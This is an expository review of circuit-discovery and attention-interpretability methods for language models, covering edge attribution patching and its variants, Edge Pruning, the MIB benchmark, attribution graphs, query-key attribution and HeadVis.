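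Blended prompts also make the KL divergence usable as a metric, since its gradient is zero at the clean prompt but not at the blended ones. Researchers then don't have to design a separate metric for each task.

Hanna and colleagues started from the output and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that led into the circuit so far, because simply keeping the top-scoring edges can leave heads with no connection to the output. They then discarded any component that was still cut off from the input. They measured faithfulness on a scale where the counterfactual run scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

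The results on GPT-2 small varied with the task. On the indirect-object task, exact edge patching soon gave circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 with the logit difference as the metric. EAP-IG did better than EAP by about 0.1 at completing date ranges and by at least 0.2 at naming the country of a capital city. The gap was largest for subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP gave a low score to an essential edge, the one from the token embedding to the first MLP. When Hanna and colleagues removed the disconnected parts of EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits, no edges were left.

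EAP-IG's scores correlate better with exact patching than EAP's, at above 0.8 on every task, but EAP's ranking of all the edges is closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG does better among roughly the top 50 edges, which have the most influence on a small circuit.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. EAP-IG again did as well as EAP or better, though they had the compute for only 100 test prompts per task. The slowest step was measuring the circuits' faithfulness, not scoring the edges.

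### Keeping token positions apart

EAP normally sums an edge's scores over all token positions. This lets opposite effects cancel and favours edges with small effects at many positions. For example, an edge that scores 1 at each of 12 positions would outrank an edge that scores 10 at the one position that determines the model's answer. When Haklay and colleagues ranked edges by their largest score at any position rather than their sum, 17.5% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with 3.6% between different samples of the data.

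Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores every position separately. The EAP formula only works when the sender and receiver are at the same position, so PEAP uses a different formula inside a head. It replaces one query, key or value with its counterfactual version, recomputes the head's output exactly, including the softmax, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that output. AtP\* corrects for saturated attention in much the same way.

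Scoring positions separately is useful only if each position plays the same role in every prompt. Even ordinary EAP needs the two prompts in a pair to be the same length. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, aligns the lengths automatically and can warn that a dataset is unsuitable before discovery starts. Pooling position-specific scores over many pairs is harder, because "war" in one prompt may correspond to the two-word "Black Plague" in another.

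Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans, such as the event, the starting year and the words between them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every edge between actual token positions in each prompt.
2. For each pair of components and spans, add up the scores of all the token-level edges that connect them, then average over prompts.
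3. Build the circuit from these span-level edges.
4. To test it on a prompt, expand each span-level edge back into all the token-level edges it covers.

A language model can write the schema. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft three versions from different samples of the data, merge them and label the prompts. The schemas improved when the researchers also showed Claude which tokens most affected the studied model's answer. The automatic schemas then gave circuits about as faithful as those from human-written schemas, and slightly more faithful for the indirect-object task in Llama-3-8B. The human-written schema for that task came from research on GPT-2 small, so it may not fit how the larger model does the task.

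Haklay and colleagues measured the share of prompts on which the circuit predicts the same token as the full model. In both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits scored high with far fewer edges than ordinary ones. On date ranges in GPT-2 small, they report orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction comes from how they count edges, because an edge chosen without regard to position enters the circuit at every position. The method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, which excludes a lot of ordinary text.

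### Learning a mask over the edges

EAP scores each edge as if all the others stayed in place. Bhaskar and colleagues instead search for a set of edges that works together. Their method, Edge Pruning, gives each edge a mask $z$ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) and trains the masks while the model's own weights stay fixed:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save every component's output $\tilde{y}_j$.
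2. Run the clean prompt, but give each component $i$ its own mixture of clean and counterfactual inputs:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big]\Big)$$

3. Measure how far the output is from the full model's, using the KL divergence, and add a penalty if the masks keep too many edges.
4. Use the gradient to adjust all the masks at once, then repeat with new prompts while gradually demanding a smaller circuit.
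5. At the end, round each mask to 0 or 1.

A mask of 0.5 would leave it unclear whether an edge belongs to the circuit, so Bhaskar and colleagues add random noise to the masks during training, stretch them to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and clip them to between 0 and 1. A value of 0.95, for example, becomes $0.95 \times 1.2 - 0.1 = 1.04$ and is then clipped to 1. They also give each component its own mask, so that training can remove all of the component's outgoing edges together. With edge masks alone, training had trouble reaching very small circuits.

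The method uses a lot of memory because each component receives a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the software must store every output separately. In an ordinary model, all components read the same running sum, called the residual stream. At 16 bits per number, the outputs of CodeLlama-13B's 1,600 heads take about 16 MB per token, compared with 10 KB for the residual stream.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on GPT-2 small with a single H100 GPU, using a version of the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit keeps about 3.4% of the edges, or 1,100. Each cell gives the run time, followed by the KL divergence from the full model (lower is better).

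| Prompts used | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18,783 s; 0.92 | 21 s; 3.47 | 2,756 s; 0.25 |
| 400 | 40,759 s; 0.88 | 43 s; 3.66 | 2,931 s; 0.22 |
| 100,000 | – | 12,260 s; 3.78 | 3,042 s; 0.20 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a good circuit here. It takes far longer than EAP on a few hundred prompts, but its time barely rises with more data because the number of training steps is fixed. EAP is slower on 100,000 prompts, more because of the software than the method, since both methods need a similar number of passes per prompt.

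The comparison is also somewhat unfair to EAP. Bhaskar and colleagues kept its top-scoring edges and didn't test EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time. Hanna and colleagues found that building the circuit outwards from the output gives more faithful circuits than keeping the top-scoring edges. On simpler tasks, with one sentence template or only "he" and "she" as answers, the three methods were much closer. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs.

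Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100 GPUs. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", with 3,840 prompts for training and 3,070 for testing. They searched for one circuit using prompts with instructions and another using prompts with three solved examples.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
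|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges common to both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the edges and come within three percentage points of the model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find them. They give the same answer as the model on 90% and 91% of those prompts, so part of their accuracy comes from answering correctly where the model is wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model relies on largely the same mechanism in both settings. The overlap between the circuits supports this, but keeping only the shared edges loses 19 points of accuracy when the prompt contains examples, so those edges leave out something important.

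The case study shows that a search over millions of edges is possible in a 13-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't explain how the model evaluates the expressions. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of one circuit by hand, and they say that interpreting hundreds of edges is still difficult.

Training edges together also doesn't solve the problem of backup heads. If either of two heads can perform the same function, a circuit with one of them works as well as a circuit with both, so the penalty on size favours leaving one out.

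### A method that needs only one run

EAP and Edge Pruning both need matched prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that these are feasible for templated tasks but much harder to construct for natural text or multi-step behaviours. Ferrando and Voita's method, from *Information Flow Routes* (2024), does not need them. It runs the model once on an ordinary prompt and keeps an edge if the sender's output vector closely resembles the receiver's input vector, which suggests that the sender contributed much of that input.

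This measures how much a component contributes, whether or not its contribution affects the answer. A head that handles grammar may write a large vector in every sentence while doing nothing to favour "Mary" over "John". *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares how language models process different languages, uses both information flow routes and path patching, and notes that information flow routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components.

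### Comparisons on a common benchmark

Most of these papers chose their own tasks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to test the methods under the same conditions. It has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a harder part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A private test set guards against methods tuned to the public prompts.

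Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, with 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. The benchmark has two scores:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk$$

The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from the model's behaviour, and the best score is 0. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly, even if they do so more strongly than the model. A circuit can therefore improve its CPR by leaving out heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. These are some of the CMD scores:

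| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | ARC harder, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
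| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learned masks) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues report that EAP-IG with blended inputs was the best method on average for both scores, CMD and CPR. For Llama-3.1, the largest model, plain EAP did as well or better on CMD in every column of the table. EAP-IG was clearly better on CPR, scoring 2.08 on the indirect-object task, for example, against 0.85 for EAP.

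Exact edge patching did surprisingly poorly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for it, and they note that testing edges one by one may not predict what happens when many change together. Uniform gradient sampling evaluates edges together, but it wasn't the best method either, and it ran out of memory on the larger models. Circuits made of whole nodes did badly partly because the scoring rule counts a head as all of its outgoing edges.

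The scores also depend on the replacement values. The benchmark gives every edge outside the circuit its counterfactual value. When EAP's search used average values instead, its CMD for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected such a gap, because the search and the test then used different replacement values.

CMD is a poor measure of the small circuits that researchers most want, because it weights each size by the range of $k$ it covers. Half of the score comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges. A method whose circuits failed completely with up to 1% of the edges but were perfect with 2% or more would score about 0.015, among the best results in the table. In Llama-3.1 8B, 1% is roughly 16,000 edges if every query head has its own key and value. The CodeLlama-13B circuits keep less than 0.04% of the edges, which is below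 the smallest size the benchmark tests.

Three teams entered new methods in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning, whose masks they initialized with EAP-IG scores. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. They tested the combination only on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, so its benefit for larger models is unknown.

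A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits prefer the right name 2.43 times as strongly as the model does. Circuits with that CPR would have a CMD of at least 1.43, but the same entry has a CMD of 0.03, so the two scores must come from different sets of circuits, one chosen to perform well and the other to match the model. A high CPR is not evidence that a circuit describes what the model does.

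Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's scoring but changed how edges are selected. They discarded edges whose scores changed sign between random resamples of the prompts, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced the greedy search with integer programming, which looks for the best valid combination of edges. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1, the method had the best CPR (2.39) and matched the best CMD. It did badly on multiple-choice questions in the same model, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09 for plain EAP.

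A third entry, by Brunello and colleagues, scored complete paths from input to output. Its CMD on the indirect-object task was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, which has about four times as many parameters.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP's propagation rules in place of ordinary gradients in EAP and EAP-IG on the benchmark's Llama-3.1 tasks. The paper concludes that RelP works well for edges between whole heads and MLPs. This extends RelP from nodes to edges, but not to a larger model. The benchmark's largest model has 8 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion in the Edge Pruning case study and 70 billion in Chinchilla.

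### Disputes over faithfulness and stability

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered circuits that people had found by hand. They acknowledged that those circuits are imperfect and that no such reference exists for a new behaviour. Hanna and colleagues showed that the measure can fail even where a reference exists. A circuit can include the right heads and still not work if it lacks a crucial connection between them. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the known indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, and the equivalent circuit for date ranges reached 51%.

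Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two tasks use the same mechanism. Hanna and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems). Of all the nodes in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit was 61% as faithful as the country circuit on the country task, but the country circuit was only 20% as faithful as the category circuit on the category task. Overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all the pairs of tasks, but mostly because very low and very high overlaps are easy to interpret.

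Testing faithfulness directly avoids these mistakes, but a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Hanna and colleagues found a fully faithful circuit for word categories using EAP-IG with the KL divergence, which exact patching failed to do, but they suspected that the circuit might have left out heads that work against the right answer. Bhaskar and colleagues add that even a circuit with perfectly faithful outputs can misrepresent how the full model computes them.

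*Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of the mistakes language models make when closing brackets, found that gradient estimates for edges gave poor circuits, so the researchers went back to exact patching of individual heads. The benchmark results suggest that edge estimates can be useful, but this failure shows that a good average on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee a usable circuit for a new one. Exact patching of heads also remains practical in a large model, taking about half an hour per prompt pair for Chinchilla with all token positions pooled.

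*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that the circuit for a behaviour varies with the inputs used to find it. Nikankin and colleagues saw similar instability within single tasks, where the same edge could score positively on some prompts and negatively on others. Random starting values seem to matter much less, since Edge Pruning found circuits of very similar size and faithfulness from different starting masks.

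Removing unstable edges can make a circuit more faithful on average, but it may also remove real parts of the mechanism. For example, a model might use an edge only when the repeated name comes first, and a filter that requires consistent signs would discard that edge. Different lists of edges can also reflect the same computation, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests. A change in the list is therefore weak evidence that the model has switched to another method, and a circuit found on one set of prompts needs a new faithfulness test before anyone applies it to another set.

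## Explaining attention with learned features instead of whole heads

A circuit made of heads is easiest to understand when each head does one job, but a head can do several. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe such a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's closed models. Earlier research had found that this head attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line. On ordinary text, it also does two unrelated jobs. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". A researcher who patched the head only on line-breaking prompts would miss the other two jobs.

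An attention head can keep the results of different jobs separate because its output has many dimensions. It can write each result in a different direction, so later components can read one without the others. An MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so later components can distinguish its different uses only by also reading the outputs of other neurons.

Many researchers therefore build circuits from learned features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations found by a separately trained network. Ideally, it represents a single interpretable concept, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle". One such network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Another, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input with only a few hidden units active at a time, so it can replace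 the MLP.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method that draws a graph of features for a single prompt. It has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs, and add back whatever its predictions missed. With this correction, the output is exactly the same as the original model's.
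3. Freeze every attention pattern and every normalisation divisor at its value on this prompt.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the output.
5. Remove the features and effects that contribute little to the output.

The result is an attribution graph. A head with a frozen pattern only takes a fixed weighted average and multiplies it by fixed matrices, so everything between two features is linear. The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

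$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from one to the other. With made-up numbers, suppose the source has an activation of 2 and lies at an earlier token, and two heads connect it to the target. The first attends to the source's token with weight 0.8 and passes on 0.5 per unit, and the second attends with weight 0.3 and passes on −0.2. Then $w = 0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.34$, and the edge has a value of 0.68. The graph contains that number but neither of the heads.

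Leaving the heads out saves a lot of computation. At each layer between two features, a route can pass through any head or skip the layer. In a model with 64 heads per layer, features ten layers apart therefore have $65^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$, routes between them, not counting the different token positions a route can pass through. One backward pass from the target sums the contributions of all these routes, so the number of passes depends on the number of active features rather than the number of heads.

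Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt that names a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, three main paths lead to the answer, one from each of the last three words of the name. Each path passes through features that promote the word's first letter. "National" has almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

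A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), uses attribution graphs in nine case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later, Anthropic released a library that makes similar graphs for open-weight models and announced it in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### What frozen attention hides

With attention patterns frozen, an attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. It leaves out the interesting part, which is how a head came to attend to the word after the previous "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues could already explain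 this in small models by studying heads, so Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method is something of a step backwards in this case.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When the model is asked what year World War II ended and option B is 1945, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the prompt but doesn't show how the model chose that option over the other two. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which the missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

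### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with query-key (QK) attribution. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and each of these is a linear function of the residual stream at one token. An SAE can write the residual stream as a sum of pieces, one for each active feature, plus a constant bias and the error that the SAE failed to reconstruct. With pieces $u_i$ at the query token and $v_j$ at the key token, and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score is

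$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)^{\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j v_j\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The function is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each side when the other stays fixed. The score therefore splits exactly into one term for every pair of a query-side and a key-side piece. (If the model normalises the residual stream first, the software treats the divisor as fixed.)

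Take a variant of the "Aunt Sally" prompt in which the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two kinds of match that raised the attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue". With made-up numbers, the main terms might be:

| | Key side: token after "Mary" | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
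| Query side: "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Query side: name of an aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.0 |

These add up to 5.3, and nearly all of it comes from the two matching pairs. One pair matches the word itself, as in ordinary induction, and the other matches a category. The two matches work independently, since Kamath and colleagues also found that the mixed pairs contributed little. They call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, because several other interactions contributed too.

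The terms explain a token's score, but the attention it gets also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token that scores 5.3 gets 88% of the attention if the only other token scores 3.3, but 12% if the other token scores 7.3. To explain why a head ignored a token, a researcher has to inspect the terms for that token as well, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important ones. In many models, the score also reflects distances that no feature represents, because these models rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position.

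The number of terms grows quickly. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token for their transcoders. If an SAE is about as sparse, each side of an attention score has 102 pieces, including the bias and the error, and the score has $102^2 = 10{,}404$ terms. These are easy to compute for one head and one pair of tokens, but all 5,120 heads of Chinchilla and all 524,800 pairs of tokens in a 1,024-token prompt would have about $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ terms.

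Kamath and colleagues therefore use an attribution graph to choose which terms to compute. They prune the graph, choose an edge between two tokens, find the heads that carry it, and list those heads' terms in order of size. They can also sum all the terms that involve one feature, which leaves about 200 totals to read.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested whether such terms predict real changes in attention. Using only the weights of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for features that should make a head in the next layer concentrate on a few key-side features. Removing one of these features at a token where it was active typically changed the attention from that token about 100 times as much as removing another feature of similar size. The changes were often small in absolute terms, with a median KL divergence of 0.01 in the least affected layer.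 By the same criterion, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B were specialised in this way, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) combines this kind of decomposition with further training that leaves few heads active. This reduces the number of scores to explain, but the explanation applies to the altered model and may not hold for the original.

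### Finding the heads behind an edge

Identifying the heads that carry an edge brings back the problem of too many routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid it by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Only one attention layer then lies between two features, so no route can pass through a chain of heads. The share of an edge that head $h$ carries, its head loading, is

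$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the two features' directions, $a_s$ and $a_t$ their activations, and $A^h_{ts}$ the attention from the target's token to the source's. In the earlier example with an edge of 0.68, and with a target activation of 1, the two heads would have loadings of 0.80 and −0.12.

The drawback is that the model's own MLPs now lie between the features, so effects through them are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the output of each attention layer, but reconstruction errors then built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs.

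In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues found a small set of heads that moved "Sally" to the final token. These heads' terms suggested two rules, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of selected heads and left the rest of the model's input intact. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". They had to remove the features in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, removing the features in fewer than half as many heads was enough.

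For the multiple-choice question, the important terms paired "correct answer" features at the key with features that represent being about to answer such a question. Steering the "correct answer" features away from B and towards another option gave results that supported this account. Error terms hid the inputs from other tokens, so it remained unclear what produced those features.

In another case, whole heads were more informative than features. The model says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The answer depended on which heads carried the information from "banana". The features on "banana" that led to each answer also differed between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the result. Kamath and colleagues describe concordance heads, which attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads, which attend to it when the colour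 doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", and scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

### Features that several heads carry

QK attribution still takes one head at a time. If a job is spread over several heads, each may look confusing alone, a possibility known as attention superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for it with multitoken transcoders, which learn features that can move between tokens. For each feature, the transcoder has three parts:

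1. An encoder calculates the feature's activation $a_f(x_k)$ at every source token $k$.
2. A head loading vector $w_f$ mixes the attention patterns of the layer's real heads into one pattern for this feature.
3. A decoder adds the feature's output direction $d_f$ at the destination token $q$, scaled by the activation that arrives there.

Together these give

$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_f d_f \sum_{k \le q} \Big(\sum_h w_{fh}\, A^h_{qk}\Big)\, a_f(x_k)$$

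In a made-up example, a feature might load 0.7 on one head and 0.3 on another, and those heads might have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.5 to a source token. If the feature's activation at the source token is 2, its contribution at the destination is $(0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5) \times 2 = 1.56$.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had readable attention patterns, and features that copy repeated text relied mostly on the known induction heads. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the features became harder to interpret, and the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This is evidence for attention superposition, though the researchers describe their results as preliminary. Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example in a real language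 model of a behaviour that can be understood only by viewing several heads together.

Multitoken transcoders take the attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain how those patterns form. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn query-side and key-side features in matched pairs, so that each query feature interacts with only one key feature. The number of interactions to sum would then equal the number of features rather than its square. In the simplest version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many other features were added, and the reconstructed patterns stayed inaccurate unless many features were active. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space where queries and keys interact into interpretable, low-dimensional components.

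*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Low-Rank Sparse Attention, which replaces a whole attention layer with many small heads that learn their own attention patterns. Only a few of these heads are active at once, and some are cleaner, more specialised versions of induction heads. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined these heads with transcoders, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* can draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

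Luger and colleagues point out that these small heads share a limit with multitoken transcoders. Each learned unit writes along only one direction, so it takes many features to represent a head that can copy any word, even if copying is really one behaviour.

### HeadVis and the catalogue of heads

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study what a head does across ordinary text. Software first computes a set of metrics for every head on a large sample and stores examples of its attention patterns. One metric, the induction score, is the head's average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. A researcher picks a head with an extreme score, looks through its examples, and chooses a pair of tokens. A server calculates the feature terms for that pair only after it is chosen, using a dictionary of 10 million features. The initial survey of heads is done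 once and can be reused for every later question, whereas a patching sweep must be repeated for each new behaviour. The survey alone does not test whether a head affects the output.

Luger and colleagues present four case studies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first is an induction head that matches sounds. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query-side feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

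The second is the line-width head with three jobs. When the researchers plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, each formed separate clusters for the three jobs. The researchers also tried one year after another in the same prompt and found that the head attends strongly from the second piece of a year to the first only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the examples nor the feature terms had shown this limit.

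Earlier work had associated the third head with choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples where it was most active was a multiple-choice question. They included sentiment labels and dialogues between two speakers, and in each the head seemed to copy content that the model had marked as relevant. Its queries and keys formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they examined only a handful of examples and could not describe it precisely enough to test.

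The fourth head attends to things that don't belong together. The researchers generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance. The weights fit this result, since a country's query and the keys of its own cities had an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere.

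On ordinary text the rule was much harder to see. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated word, "a". The feature terms showed that an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a", and that these features acted as the foreign item. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so the difference in country explains only part of the original 0.87. Luger and colleagues think the rule only partly describes how the head handles places.

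Luger and colleagues concluded from their own cases and earlier research that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Wang and colleagues named the heads in the indirect-object circuit after their behaviour on one narrow task, so a name such as "name mover" may describe only a small part of what the head does.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers HeadVis for open models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that the site's catalogue had over 36,000 heads from 37 models by June 2026. That averages about 1,000 heads per model, so most of the models must have far fewer than Chinchilla's 5,120. A search tool ranks heads by metrics such as the induction score. All the data come from a single text collection, so a head that specialises in something rare in that collection may look inactive.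 The version that Anthropic made public also doesn't let users type in new sentences or rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, both of which the fourth case study relied on.

### What learned features cost

Using features avoids testing every head, but someone must first train a dictionary of features for each model. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of resources up front, which is worthwhile only if researchers reuse the dictionary for many prompts.

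The parameter count rises steeply with depth, because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. In a model of Chinchilla's shape, with a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, a feature would write to 40.5 layers on average and need about 340,000 parameters. Ten million features would need 3.4 trillion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as the model itself. Ordinary transcoders, whose features each write to one layer, would need about 164 billion for the same number of features.

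Drawing each graph also takes compute. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which compares ways of deciding how many features stay active in each layer, used 360 active features per token and scored graphs for only 100 prompts. With that many features per token, a 100-token prompt has 36,000 to trace, about seven times the number of attention heads in Chinchilla. To study a single behaviour on a long prompt, patching every head at all token positions at once could take less compute than drawing a graph.

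Even a dictionary that takes a lot of compute to train reconstructs the model imperfectly. On an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the model for half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases and those the model got wrong. Adding the reconstruction errors back makes the outputs match, but each error enters the graph as a node with no inputs and no readable meaning. Two scores measure how much of a graph these nodes account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes, and the completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes.

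| Dictionary with 10 million features, 18-layer model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Errors can make up most of the nodes on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled letters, the model refused, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal to its source because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors.

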